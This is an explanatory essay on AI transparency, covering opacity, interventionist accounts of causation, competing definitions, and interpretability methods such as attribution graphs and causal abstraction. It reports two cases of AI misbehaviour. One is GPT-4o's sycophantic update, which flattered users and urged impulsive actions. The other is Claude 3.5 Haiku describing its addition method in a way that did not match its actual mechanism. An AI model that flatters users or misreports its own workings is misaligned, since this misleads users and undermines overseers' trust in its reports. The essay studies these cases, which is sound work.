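# Transparency of AI Systems: Interpretability, Explainability and Qualitative Accounts of Causation

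## How an AI model is built and why it is hard to understand

Transparency is the degree to which a person can understand what causes an AI system to behave as it does. Programmers who write ordinary software line by line can usually trace a result back to the instructions that produced it. The developers of most current AI systems cannot, because they set up a procedure to find the part that produces the results instead of writing it themselves. Interpretability researchers look for the mechanism inside a model, while explainability researchers look for the reasons behind a particular output. Much everyday knowledge of AI systems is less precise than either and consists of statements about what tends to influence what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the technical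 obstacles to managing the risks of AI.

### From data to weights

An invented bank's lending formula is small enough to show every part of a model at once:

score = 0.5 × monthly income (in thousands of euros) − 2 × missed payments + 0.2 × years at current address

The bank approves anyone who scores 1 or more. One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for two years. The score is 1.5 − 2 + 0.4 = −0.1, and the bank refuses the loan.

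The numbers 0.5, −2 and 0.2 are the model's weights, which set how strongly each input raises or lowers the score. A loan officer could choose them by judgement. With machine learning, the bank instead gathers records of earlier borrowers, including whether they repaid, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the scores fit those records as well as possible.

A neural network connects many units like this. Stein and Raidl (2026) give the standard definition in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a function that works roughly like a threshold. Its output becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. The bank's formula, with its cut-off at 1, amounts to a network with a single neuron.

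The value that a neuron takes for a given input is its activation. Activations change with each input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. For example, the weight that takes 2 points off for a missed payment is the same for every applicant, but the score, which is an activation, can differ between applicants.

Training needs some signal of how wrong the model currently is. Engineers supply it with a loss function, which turns the gap between the model's output and the right answer into a single number. The algorithm works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it:

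new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that the engineers choose. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight. The weight starts at 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The output is 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, and with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises from 1 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error has dropped to 5.76. After about ten repetitions the weight settles close to 3, the value that gives the right answer.

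Developers of large models apply the same kind of step to billions of weights at once. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. During pre-training, a model that produces text is trained mostly to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers then post-train the model by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others (reinforcement learning). Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The public usually uses a system, such as ChatGPT, that combines one or more models with filters, search tools and an interface, so some causes of its behaviour may lie outside the model.

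### Why seeing the weights is not enough

A developer can print out every weight in a finished network and record every activation as it runs. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) observes that developers typically have this access, yet are often the first to call for explanations. The network is hard to understand partly because its weights interact. In the bank's formula, a missed payment subtracts 2 whatever the applicant earns. In a network with many layers, the effect of one weight depends on activations that depend on many other weights, and because the threshold functions are non-linear, the effects do not just add up. Individual weights may also not show what the network has learned. Zednik cites research on networks that came to represent abstract properties of their data in ways that did not map neatly onto individual weights, so someone could know every weight in such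 a network and still not know what it represents.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point about water. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of computer tape, and it would be hard to recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

A computation too long for anyone to read can still be intelligible if somebody wrote the rule it follows. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The machine spent more than a month checking 1,834 cases, and no human can go through all its steps. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the two mathematicians still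 understood exactly what their program did. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it had reached and how far the check had got. Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a neural network to sort such cases into colourable and not colourable, and who never finds it making an error. The mathematician might know which case the network was processing but could not say how it was evaluating that case.

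### Opacity and its sources

Philosophers call this condition opacity. Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Stein and Raidl remark that writers often leave "epistemically relevant" vague. Zednik counts an element as epistemically relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the final output. Such an element could be a weight, an abstract pattern or a physical component of the machine, depending on who is asking.

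It follows that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person. Zednik shows why this matters with the example of a loan-risk system. The teller who types in an application needs to know what goes in each field and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the system needs to identify whatever lies between input and output, and to be able to change it. An applicant wants to know what counted against the application. The invented bank's formula is short and transparent to the person who wrote it, but it is opaque to an applicant who has only the letter of refusal.

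That applicant's problem is secrecy, the first of three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in an influential 2016 paper. A firm may keep a model secret to protect its business, and publishing the model would remove this kind of opacity completely. The second source is lack of expertise. Even a public formula means nothing to a reader who cannot follow formulas or code, though education or a competent adviser can help. The third is the scale of learned models, whose mathematics does not match the way people reason, and neither publication nor education is enough to overcome it. Debates about "black boxes" go wrong when they treat the three sources as one, because each needs a different remedy. All three can also be present at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most advanced models, partly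 because companies protect trade secrets, and these models are also among the largest.

It is less clear whether opacity from scale is permanent. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that people cannot understand in practice from systems that nobody could understand even in principle, and they hold that virtually all models built from large datasets are opaque in both ways. The claim about practice is easy to accept, because even experts cannot work through so many connections, and developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. The claim about principle is weaker, because one of their grounds for it is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, which is a reason to expect change. Humphreys uses the term "essential" opacity for cases in which a person's nature makes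 the relevant knowledge impossible. Zednik reads that impossibility as practical, a result of limited time, money and computing power, so better tools could reduce it. Some of what a network encodes may still be hard to put into human terms. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys later described deep networks as having "representational opacity", and it discusses machine-built features that have no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

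Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the patterns a finished network encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how its weights developed during training. Søgaard had earlier made a similar distinction between inference-opacity and training-opacity in *On the opacity of deep neural networks*. Duede and Davey call the training procedure transparent and note that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. This only appears to contradict Stein and Raidl, because a person can know the update rule perfectly without knowing how the weights will develop.

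Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to the complexity of training. The outcome is sensitive to the data and to how engineers set the starting weights. Training also involves feedback, because each weight's update depends on the current values of all the others and then alters their next updates, so there is no one-way chain of causes to follow. To show how fast small differences can grow, they use a formula from population biology in which each new value is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value. A starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53 after ten rounds, while 0.52 gives about 0.996.

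Their evidence about actual networks is more modest. Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that the method of drawing the starting weights could change a network's test error by up to 12%, and in 2015 He and colleagues reported a network that trained successfully with one method and failed to train with another. These experiments compared methods of drawing weights, not the effects of a tiny change to the weights themselves, and Stein and Raidl acknowledge that what counts as a small change is debatable. They also suggest that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would alter how networks learn, but the experiments cannot establish this. Still, engineers can have the code, the data and every intermediate weight and not understand why training went the way it did.

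### Causes as things one could change

Someone who asks why a system behaved as it did wants to know what caused the behavior. Interventionism is the most useful account of causation for this purpose. It holds, roughly, that one factor causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second (Woodward, 2007, *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*).

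Suppose a radio has a volume knob and a small display that shows the setting. The music is loud when the display reads 8 and soft when it reads 2, so a listener who only watches could predict the loudness equally well from the display or the knob. Turning the knob changes the loudness, but sticking a paper "8" over the display does not. Woodward's own example is a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because air pressure causes both, so forcing the needle down will not make it rain.

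If the person who turns the radio's knob also shuts the door, a drop in loudness doesn't show that the knob had any effect. To isolate the knob's effect, the change must be an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as "surgical". It sets the value of one factor, leaves the other causes of the outcome as they were, and can affect the outcome only through that factor. The size of the effect is then the difference between the outcomes at two settings of the factor, against the same background. This difference can depend on the background, since turning the knob doesn't change the loudness of an unplugged radio.

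In the loan model, anyone can do this by hand. Changing missed payments to 0 while keeping income and address the same raises the score from −0.1 to 1.9, which means approval. Raising only income, from 3 to 4, brings the score to 0.4, which still means refusal. Income is still a cause of the decision, because an income of 5.2 would bring the score to exactly 1. This is why Woodward says that people who want control need to know which changes make a difference, how, and in what circumstances, not just that one thing causes another.

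"Had the applicant missed no payments, the bank would have approved the loan" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different. In Woodward's account, an intervention changes that one fact and leaves its history unchanged, so the applicant's income stays at 3. This rules out arguing that a person with a clean record would probably have had a higher income too, because that argument works backwards from the changed fact to what might have produced it.

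Critics say the account is circular because any definition of an intervention already refers to causes. Its defenders concede that it does not reduce causation to anything simpler. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they reply that an experimenter can know that a change could affect the outcome only through the factor being tested, without yet knowing whether that factor has any effect, and so can still learn from the experiment. Software suits such experiments unusually well because an engineer, unlike a doctor with a patient, can run the same model twice on the same input with one number changed.

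### The over-agreeable assistant

A chat assistant that agrees with its users too readily is much harder to understand than the bank's formula, which has only three weights. Suppose a user describes a business plan with an obvious flaw, says it took a year of work, and asks for an opinion. The assistant calls the plan excellent.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a large-scale case. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, and then withdrew the update within days.

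OpenAI's explanation concerns reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model produces responses, several reward signals rate them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Standard pre-launch tests and a trial with a small number of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy.

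If OpenAI is right, part of the cause was the weakening of a check. Some philosophers would not call that a cause, because they require a continuous physical process from cause to effect. An interventionist would call it a cause if restoring the check, while keeping everything else the same, reduced the flattery. OpenAI's post reports no such comparison. The company had changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, so it hedges its diagnosis.

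Such a comparison would also answer only a question about training. Finding out why the assistant praised this particular plan calls for interventions closer to its response. The user could submit the same plan as a stranger's work and see whether the assistant still praises it. An engineer could go further and change the model's activations while it processes the request.

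## What transparency means when defined broadly

The user who submits the same plan as a stranger's work learns something about why the assistant praised it, and the engineer who changes the model's activations learns something different. Whether either has made the assistant more transparent depends on the definition, and writers on AI use many. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethics guidelines for AI and found transparency in 73, more than any other principle. This figure overstates the agreement, because they counted eight terms under that heading, among them explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. Guidelines that call for disclosure also differ over what to disclose. Some list the source code, and others list the system's limitations, its use of data, who is responsible for it or how much money is invested in AI.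 Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

### Disagreement over the terms

Researchers even disagree about whether transparency includes interpretability or the reverse. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides interpretability into two parts. One is transparency, which means understanding how a model works. The other is post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model, such as similar past cases, but may not show how the model works.

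Lipton then distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution. The bank's formula is simulatable and decomposable. A formula of the same kind with 10,000 inputs would not be simulatable, so Lipton denies that simple types of model are inherently transparent. A compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Intuitive meanings can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age and infancy.

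*IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on a draft standard for autonomous systems, treats transparency as the broader term and explainability as the part of it that non-experts can access. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt treats interpretability and transparency as parallel terms. Interpretability concerns how a system works and behaves, and transparency concerns how people designed, tested and govern it. By that usage, OpenAI's account of its pre-launch tests made GPT-4o more transparent, while finding the activations behind its flattery would make it more interpretable.

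Specialists confuse interpretability with explainability too. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) credit Lipton with a scheme that has explainability at the top, but the top term in his 2016 paper is interpretability. They also had to correct their definition of explainability after publication, because they had taken it from researchers who were defining interpretability.

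Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides the subject by what a person knows about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data.

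Creel concludes that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and she gives examples. Cosmologists who implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, discovered coding errors only by comparing the results. Nobody in the field had noticed the errors before. The cosmologists had known what the software was meant to compute, but not how the code actually computed it. In another example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt the data, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

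### A definition built on causes

Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers treat transparency as a property of the system and others as a matter of what people know. Vaassen (2022) treats it in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* as a relation between a system and a person. On this account, an AI system is transparent to a person to the extent that the person "is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes".

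In Vaassen's simplified account, someone grasps such an explanation when they know what caused the outcome and understand how the outcome varies with those causes. He uses "cause" in roughly the interventionist sense. If a candidate would have got the job with better references and an otherwise identical application, then the weak references explain the rejection. This can be true even if references appear nowhere in the code, because a trained system may encode their importance only implicitly.

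The definition also covers events that have not happened. Someone who plans to apply next year can ask which factors would count, and the answer is a causal explanation of a hypothetical decision. Transparency also comes in degrees, since a person may know only some of the causes of a decision. The phrase "in a position to" seems to allow that a system is transparent to an engineer who has never looked into a given decision but easily could. Vaassen also argues that opaque systems threaten people's autonomy, but one can accept his definition without accepting that argument.

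Vaassen holds that no single level of description is right for every question. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, apply this idea to opacity. They agree with Zednik that opacity depends on who is asking, and add that it also depends on the purpose and the level of description. For example, researchers who model human vision regard deep networks, the usual example of a black box, as more transparent than rule-based systems, because the networks show how something built like a brain could do the task.

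Together, these ideas define transparency broadly as the degree to which a given person is in a position to grasp what causes a given behaviour of a given system, at a given grain. Grain is the level of detail at which someone describes the causes, from single model components to broad tendencies. The focus on causes and the reference to a person come from Vaassen, and the dependence on level is prominent in Facchini and Termine, but none of them states the combined definition in this form. The definition uses "behaviour" instead of Vaassen's "outcomes" to make clear that it covers tendencies across many outputs as well as single ones.

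Interpretability, explainability and qualitative causal accounts all fall under this definition, though sorting them this way is again a synthesis. Suppose three people study the over-agreeable assistant:

- An engineer finds a pattern of activations that appears when a user seems emotionally invested, suppresses it, and sees the praise disappear. She has learned part of the mechanism, which is interpretability.
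- The user finds that the assistant criticises the same plan once the remark about a year of work is gone. He can now explain this particular answer.
- A tester who compares thousands of conversations concludes that the assistant praises work more readily when users present it as their own, especially if they sound anxious. That is a qualitative causal account.

All three know something about what causes the flattery, and none of them could work out the others' findings from their own.

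Other writers use the word almost this broadly. *IEEE P7001* defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, at a level of abstraction meaningful to the recipient. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) cites an earlier view of transparency as what enables a user to "understand the cause of a decision". Vaassen is convinced that a causal account can capture most of the field's more specific notions, including simulatability, but he does not argue for this. Creel's three kinds of knowledge fit such an account easily, because changing the algorithm, the code or the conditions of a particular run could change the output.

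The definition concerns the causes of a system's behaviour, which may differ from the causes of the phenomenon it models. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The data did show fewer deaths among these patients, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knows that an entry for asthma lowers the score knows a cause of the model's behaviour, but she would be wrong to conclude from this that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Facchini and Termine use "causal opacity" to mean a model's failure to reveal the causes of the phenomenon that scientists use it to study. A model could be opaque in that sense and still be transparent in the broad sense.

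### Four hard cases

If a developer published every weight of a large network, readers could see all the numbers but, like the network's own developers, would not know why the network behaves as it does. In Creel's terms, they would lack functional transparency, even if they could trace every neuron's response to an image. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford similarly complain that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works.

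On the broad definition, publication alone adds almost no transparency for an ordinary user, but it can add a good deal for a researcher with the equipment to run experiments on the weights. The phrase "in a position to grasp" is also somewhat vague. A laboratory might work the network out after ten years, and the definition does not specify how much effort is too much. Lipton's "reasonable time" is vague in the same way, and he replies that human cognition is so limited that the uncertainty can span only several orders of magnitude. That is a wide margin for a yes-or-no test. It matters less for a definition that measures degrees, because a system can count as less transparent the more work it takes to understand.

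**Prediction without causal knowledge.** Mittelstadt reports that some researchers call a model interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict what it will do. Suppose the invented bank's filing department puts a yellow sticker on the folder of every applicant with a poor payment record, and the bank refuses exactly those applicants. A clerk who has noticed the stickers can predict every decision, but he doesn't know what causes the refusals, since removing a sticker would not get anyone a loan. The system therefore remains opaque to him on the broad definition. Creel makes a similar judgment about a well-known political science model, which predicts that the governing party will win re-election if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but she considers the model opaque until someone explains the processes behind it.

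The verdict changes if the predictor can also say what the bank would do with hypothetical applications, including copies of real ones with a single entry changed. On an interventionist view, a person who knows that the score would rise by 2 if one missed payment were removed, with everything else unchanged, knows a causal fact. Someone who knows all such facts understands how the inputs cause the decisions, even if she knows nothing about the mechanism in between, so the system is transparent to her at a coarse grain but opaque at a fine one. Predictive skill is therefore good evidence of transparency only when the test includes altered inputs, because clerks who rely on stickers would pass a test made up of ordinary cases.

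A causal explanation can be true but useless. "The assistant praised your plan because it was trained" is true, since an untrained network would have produced gibberish. But it doesn't help the user understand the praise, because an assistant that harshly criticized the plan would also have been trained. Vaassen gives a similar example, in which a rejected applicant learns that submitting an application caused the rejection letter, even though successful applicants also submitted applications.

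The broad definition can deal with this if one describes the behaviour precisely enough. Training explains why the assistant writes sentences and not gibberish, but not why it praised this plan instead of criticising it, which is what the user was asking. Vaassen's other example has a different problem. It says that someone did not get a government job because the application activated node 64879508, which activated one further node and inhibited another. This could be exactly what made the difference, and it might be informative to an engineer, but it means nothing to an applicant who does not know what the nodes do.

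People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is useful. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library's copy machine. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, and 94% of the time when they said they were in a rush. When they said only that they had to make copies, which is no reason to jump the queue, they succeeded 93% of the time. Letting a stranger make a few copies is a small favor, so the result does not show that people would accept an empty reason for a refused mortgage. It does support Weller's worry that a company could use empty explanations to soothe its users, which would benefit the company even though the explanations are meant for the users.

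Many people would count a label that says "this is AI" as transparency, and the levels of transparency in *IEEE P7001* for the general public begin with it. Under the draft standard, an autonomous system should be hard to mistake for anything else and should identify itself at the start of an interaction. This fits poorly with the draft's own definition of transparency, since the label seems to give no information about the causes of any decision.

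A label identifying a customer service agent as an AI system gives customers some very coarse information about causes. It helps explain why a polite answer arrives within a second at three in the morning, and why an insult gets the same polite answer, which customers might otherwise attribute to patience or good manners. It does not help explain why the system refused a refund. On the broad definition, the label therefore provides a little transparency about the general character of the replies and none about particular decisions. A company that has only put up a label can't truthfully say that its refund decisions are transparent.

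### Transparency as information

Some philosophers define transparency in terms of information instead of causes. They define it as a state of affairs in which relevant, understandable information about something is available and accessible to an audience and sufficient for that audience's purpose. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* attributes a shorter definition to Vakarelov and Rogerson, who require the information to be sufficient and accessible.

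This approach has the advantage of applying to organisations and procedures as well as to models. It also separates transparency from openness, because a leak can make a secretive company more transparent without making it more open. Requiring understandability and relevance excludes the unreadable weights and the useless cause, just as the causal definition does.

When the audience wants to know why a system behaves as it does, the relevant information is about causes, so the information and causal views of transparency nearly coincide. The information view is wider because it also covers questions such as who paid for the system or who is liable for its mistakes. But for questions about behaviour, only the causal view provides a test of relevance, which is whether intervening on a factor changes the behaviour.

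The emphasis in *IEEE P7001* on a transfer of information raises a separate problem. The user who discovers by experiment that the assistant goes easy on him understands it better, even though the system's designers have given him nothing beyond the replies themselves. A definition of transparency should count that understanding. The draft standard also has to add honesty as an extra condition, while the causal definition already requires it, because nobody can understand a cause by believing a false account of it.

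### Transparency as answerability

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, propose that a system is transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that the role's legitimate questions can be answered from the system's structure. A role, such as candidate, recruiter or auditor, comes with rights and duties that determine which questions are legitimate. They represent a decision process as a network of sites that hold information and channels that transform it. A question is answerable if the network settles it. They borrow this idea from inquisitive semantics, a branch of logic that defines a question by the states of information that would settle it.

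They applied the method to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it. The hiring process combines the supplier's tool with the municipality's own procedure, so the reason for a rejection may not lie in either part alone. The team can ask whether any part of the process contains an answer, whether that answer is lost between the supplier and the municipality, and whether a person in a given role can reach it. Studies that examine only a model easily miss such gaps. A broad definition of transparency should therefore cover the whole hiring process, since that is often the "system" whose behaviour a rejected candidate wants to understand.

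Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave out whether anyone understands the answer. They consider comprehension important but argue that a true answer must exist first, since no presentation can help if the process never recorded the relevant information. They also expect people to follow answers more easily when the questions come from their own role. True answers do seem necessary for transparency, but they aren't enough, because a system could be fully answerable to a candidate who understands none of its answers.

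In another respect, answerability is broader than knowledge of causes. "Was I hired?" is one of the team's examples of a legitimate question, and it can be answered without mentioning any cause. An institution may owe people such answers, but the answers alone would not help anyone understand how the institution decides.

### Whether causes bring understanding

A more basic doubt is whether knowing causes produces understanding at all. According to Vaassen, Páez argued in 2019 that causal explanation is ill-suited to capturing how people understand what AI algorithms produce. Vaassen refers to replies by Erasmus and colleagues rather than answering the objection himself.

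Common practice gives the doubt some support. Mittelstadt points out that many methods in the field produce a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, and that this model serves as the explanation in place of a statement of causes. People may well feel that they understand the system better, even though it does not work like its imitation. But Mittelstadt regards these imitations as tools for deriving explanatory statements about the original, which suggests a reply to the doubt. If a simplified model correctly shows that more missed payments lead to refusal among low earners, it conveys a true causal statement about those applicants and to that extent increases transparency. If it gets the dependence wrong, people who study it will feel that they understand the system when they do not.

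The reply does not fully remove the doubt. Vaassen concedes that too many causes can confuse a person, and that transparency and understanding do not correspond one to one. A patient might know which measurements led a system to recommend surgery and still not see why those measurements matter. The broad definition is compatible with this, because it covers what a person is in a position to grasp about a system's behaviour, not everything that might count as understanding.

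### Whether to give up the word

A more drastic response to the disorder in the guidelines is to ask for something more specific than transparency. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that the word has too many meanings to express a precise policy aim. They list seven, ranging from disclosing how a company collects data to disclosing what others need to reproduce a system's performance. This ambiguity, they say, leads policymakers to make vague demands and engineers to solve problems that nobody had raised. They would use narrower terms for concrete aims and keep "transparency" only for a general ideal, in which information is honest, suits the recipient in content and level of detail, and helps explain behaviour that users see for themselves.

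Their diagnosis is convincing, and it exposes a limitation of the broad definition, which accepts accounts at many levels of detail but covers only why a system behaves as it does. A clear privacy policy is transparency in one of the seven senses that Mei and colleagues list, but it usually reveals nothing about the causes of a system's behavior. Readers used to the wider sense will have to adjust. On the other hand, the team's own ideal agrees with the causal definition. They prefer explanations that establish a true causal relationship, because these show users how their inputs affect the output, and they doubt that it is honest to offer users explanations based on anything less.

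Specifying all four parts of the broad definition also provides most of the precision that Mei and colleagues ask for. The demand "Make lending algorithms transparent" is as vague as they say. "Tell each refused applicant which entries in the application, if different, would have led this model to approve the loan" specifies a system, a person, a behaviour and a level of detail, and an engineer could check whether the bank has complied.

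## Interpretability as knowledge of the mechanism inside a model

Interpretability is knowledge of the mechanism inside a model that turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who reads a bank's lending formula has this knowledge, because the formula is the whole mechanism and a loan officer can repeat every step on paper. A large neural network also has a mechanism, but it emerged from training, so researchers have to discover it afterwards.

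Developers can read every weight and activation in a model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) argues that they still lack a description that is both short enough to understand and true of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such descriptions.

Researchers can work out the complete mechanism inside a very small network. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to add whole numbers and whose mechanism the researchers completely verified. They then inserted this transformer into a larger untrained network and trained the combination to add and subtract. The larger network reused much of the addition mechanism for both tasks. Commercial language models are much harder to understand. Anthropic, which makes Claude,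 acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

Investigating a language model by checking which inputs activate each neuron usually fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. A probable reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons for three concepts, and only one concept comes up at a time. It could represent football with activations of 1 and 0, cheese with 0 and 1, and Portugal with 1 and 1. Each neuron then responds to two unrelated concepts, but the pattern across both neurons identifies the concept.

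Researchers call such a pattern a feature if it seems to stand for something recognisable, like a word, a place or a step in a plan. A circuit is a set of features or other components, together with the connections through which they produce a particular behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare features to the cells of an organism, though they admit that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

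Lindsey and colleagues work at Anthropic and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Their method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* sets out in detail, produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one answer:

1. The researchers train a replacement for the layers that process each word separately. It imitates the original neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once.
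2. They read passages of text that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. They run a prompt through the replacement model. Wherever its activations differ from the original's, they add a correction, which they cannot interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer, drop the weak connections, and group related features by hand.
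5. They go back to the original model and suppress or swap features to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original.

For example, the researchers asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. It could have memorised the answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph showed both a direct connection from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered Sacramento. The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, as it should if the model reasons in two stages.

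### How the model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it uses two paths at once. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92, which estimates the size of the answer. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, which gives only the last digit. The model combines the two results to get 95.

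When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A user who relied on the model's explanation would have a clear but false account of the mechanism.

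The same last-digit feature was active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The correct year is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence for the label, because the intervention worked in a context unlike the sums on which the label was based.

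We know less about how much of the model such findings cover. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and even there the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also misses anything that works by changing the attention patterns. In a study of how the model finds the opposite of "small", one crucial step seemed to work this way and was missing from the graph. The addition study shows that the model uses this mechanism on some sums, but not how common such tidy mechanisms are.

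### Testing a simple description of a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm is a true description of a complicated network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build on earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. A researcher first assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of components in the network, and may leave some components out. She then needs a rule that translates the activations of each group into a value of its variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every matching pair of interventions has matching results:

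translation of (network after a change) = algorithm after the translated change

The translation determines how detailed the description is, because it merges many activations into one value. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the choice of how much detail to include with a philosopher's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since this suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one.

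*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains how to test such a claim with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b, stores the result at some location in its hidden layers, and then adds c. A researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at that location, which should represent 9. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6, but replaces the activations at that location with the recorded ones. This swap is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12.

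If the location had no effect, the output would still be 6, and if it held the finished total, the output would be 15. An output of 12 rules out both possibilities, but it does not identify which two numbers the network adds first. The network would also output 12 if the location held b + c, by adding 11 to 1, or a + c, by adding 10 to 2. A similar example in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* separates the three hypotheses by using (1, 3, 5) instead of (1, 2, 3). The output should then be 14 if the location holds a + b, 12 if it holds b + c, and 13 if it holds a + c.

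A convincing test therefore needs many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of them for which the swap gives the output that the simple hypothesis predicts:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the predicted output ÷ swaps tested

If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, so researchers usually test a sample of the pairs. Even a perfect score for a + b would confirm only part of the hypothesis, and the researcher would still have to find the location that holds c and test it in the same way.

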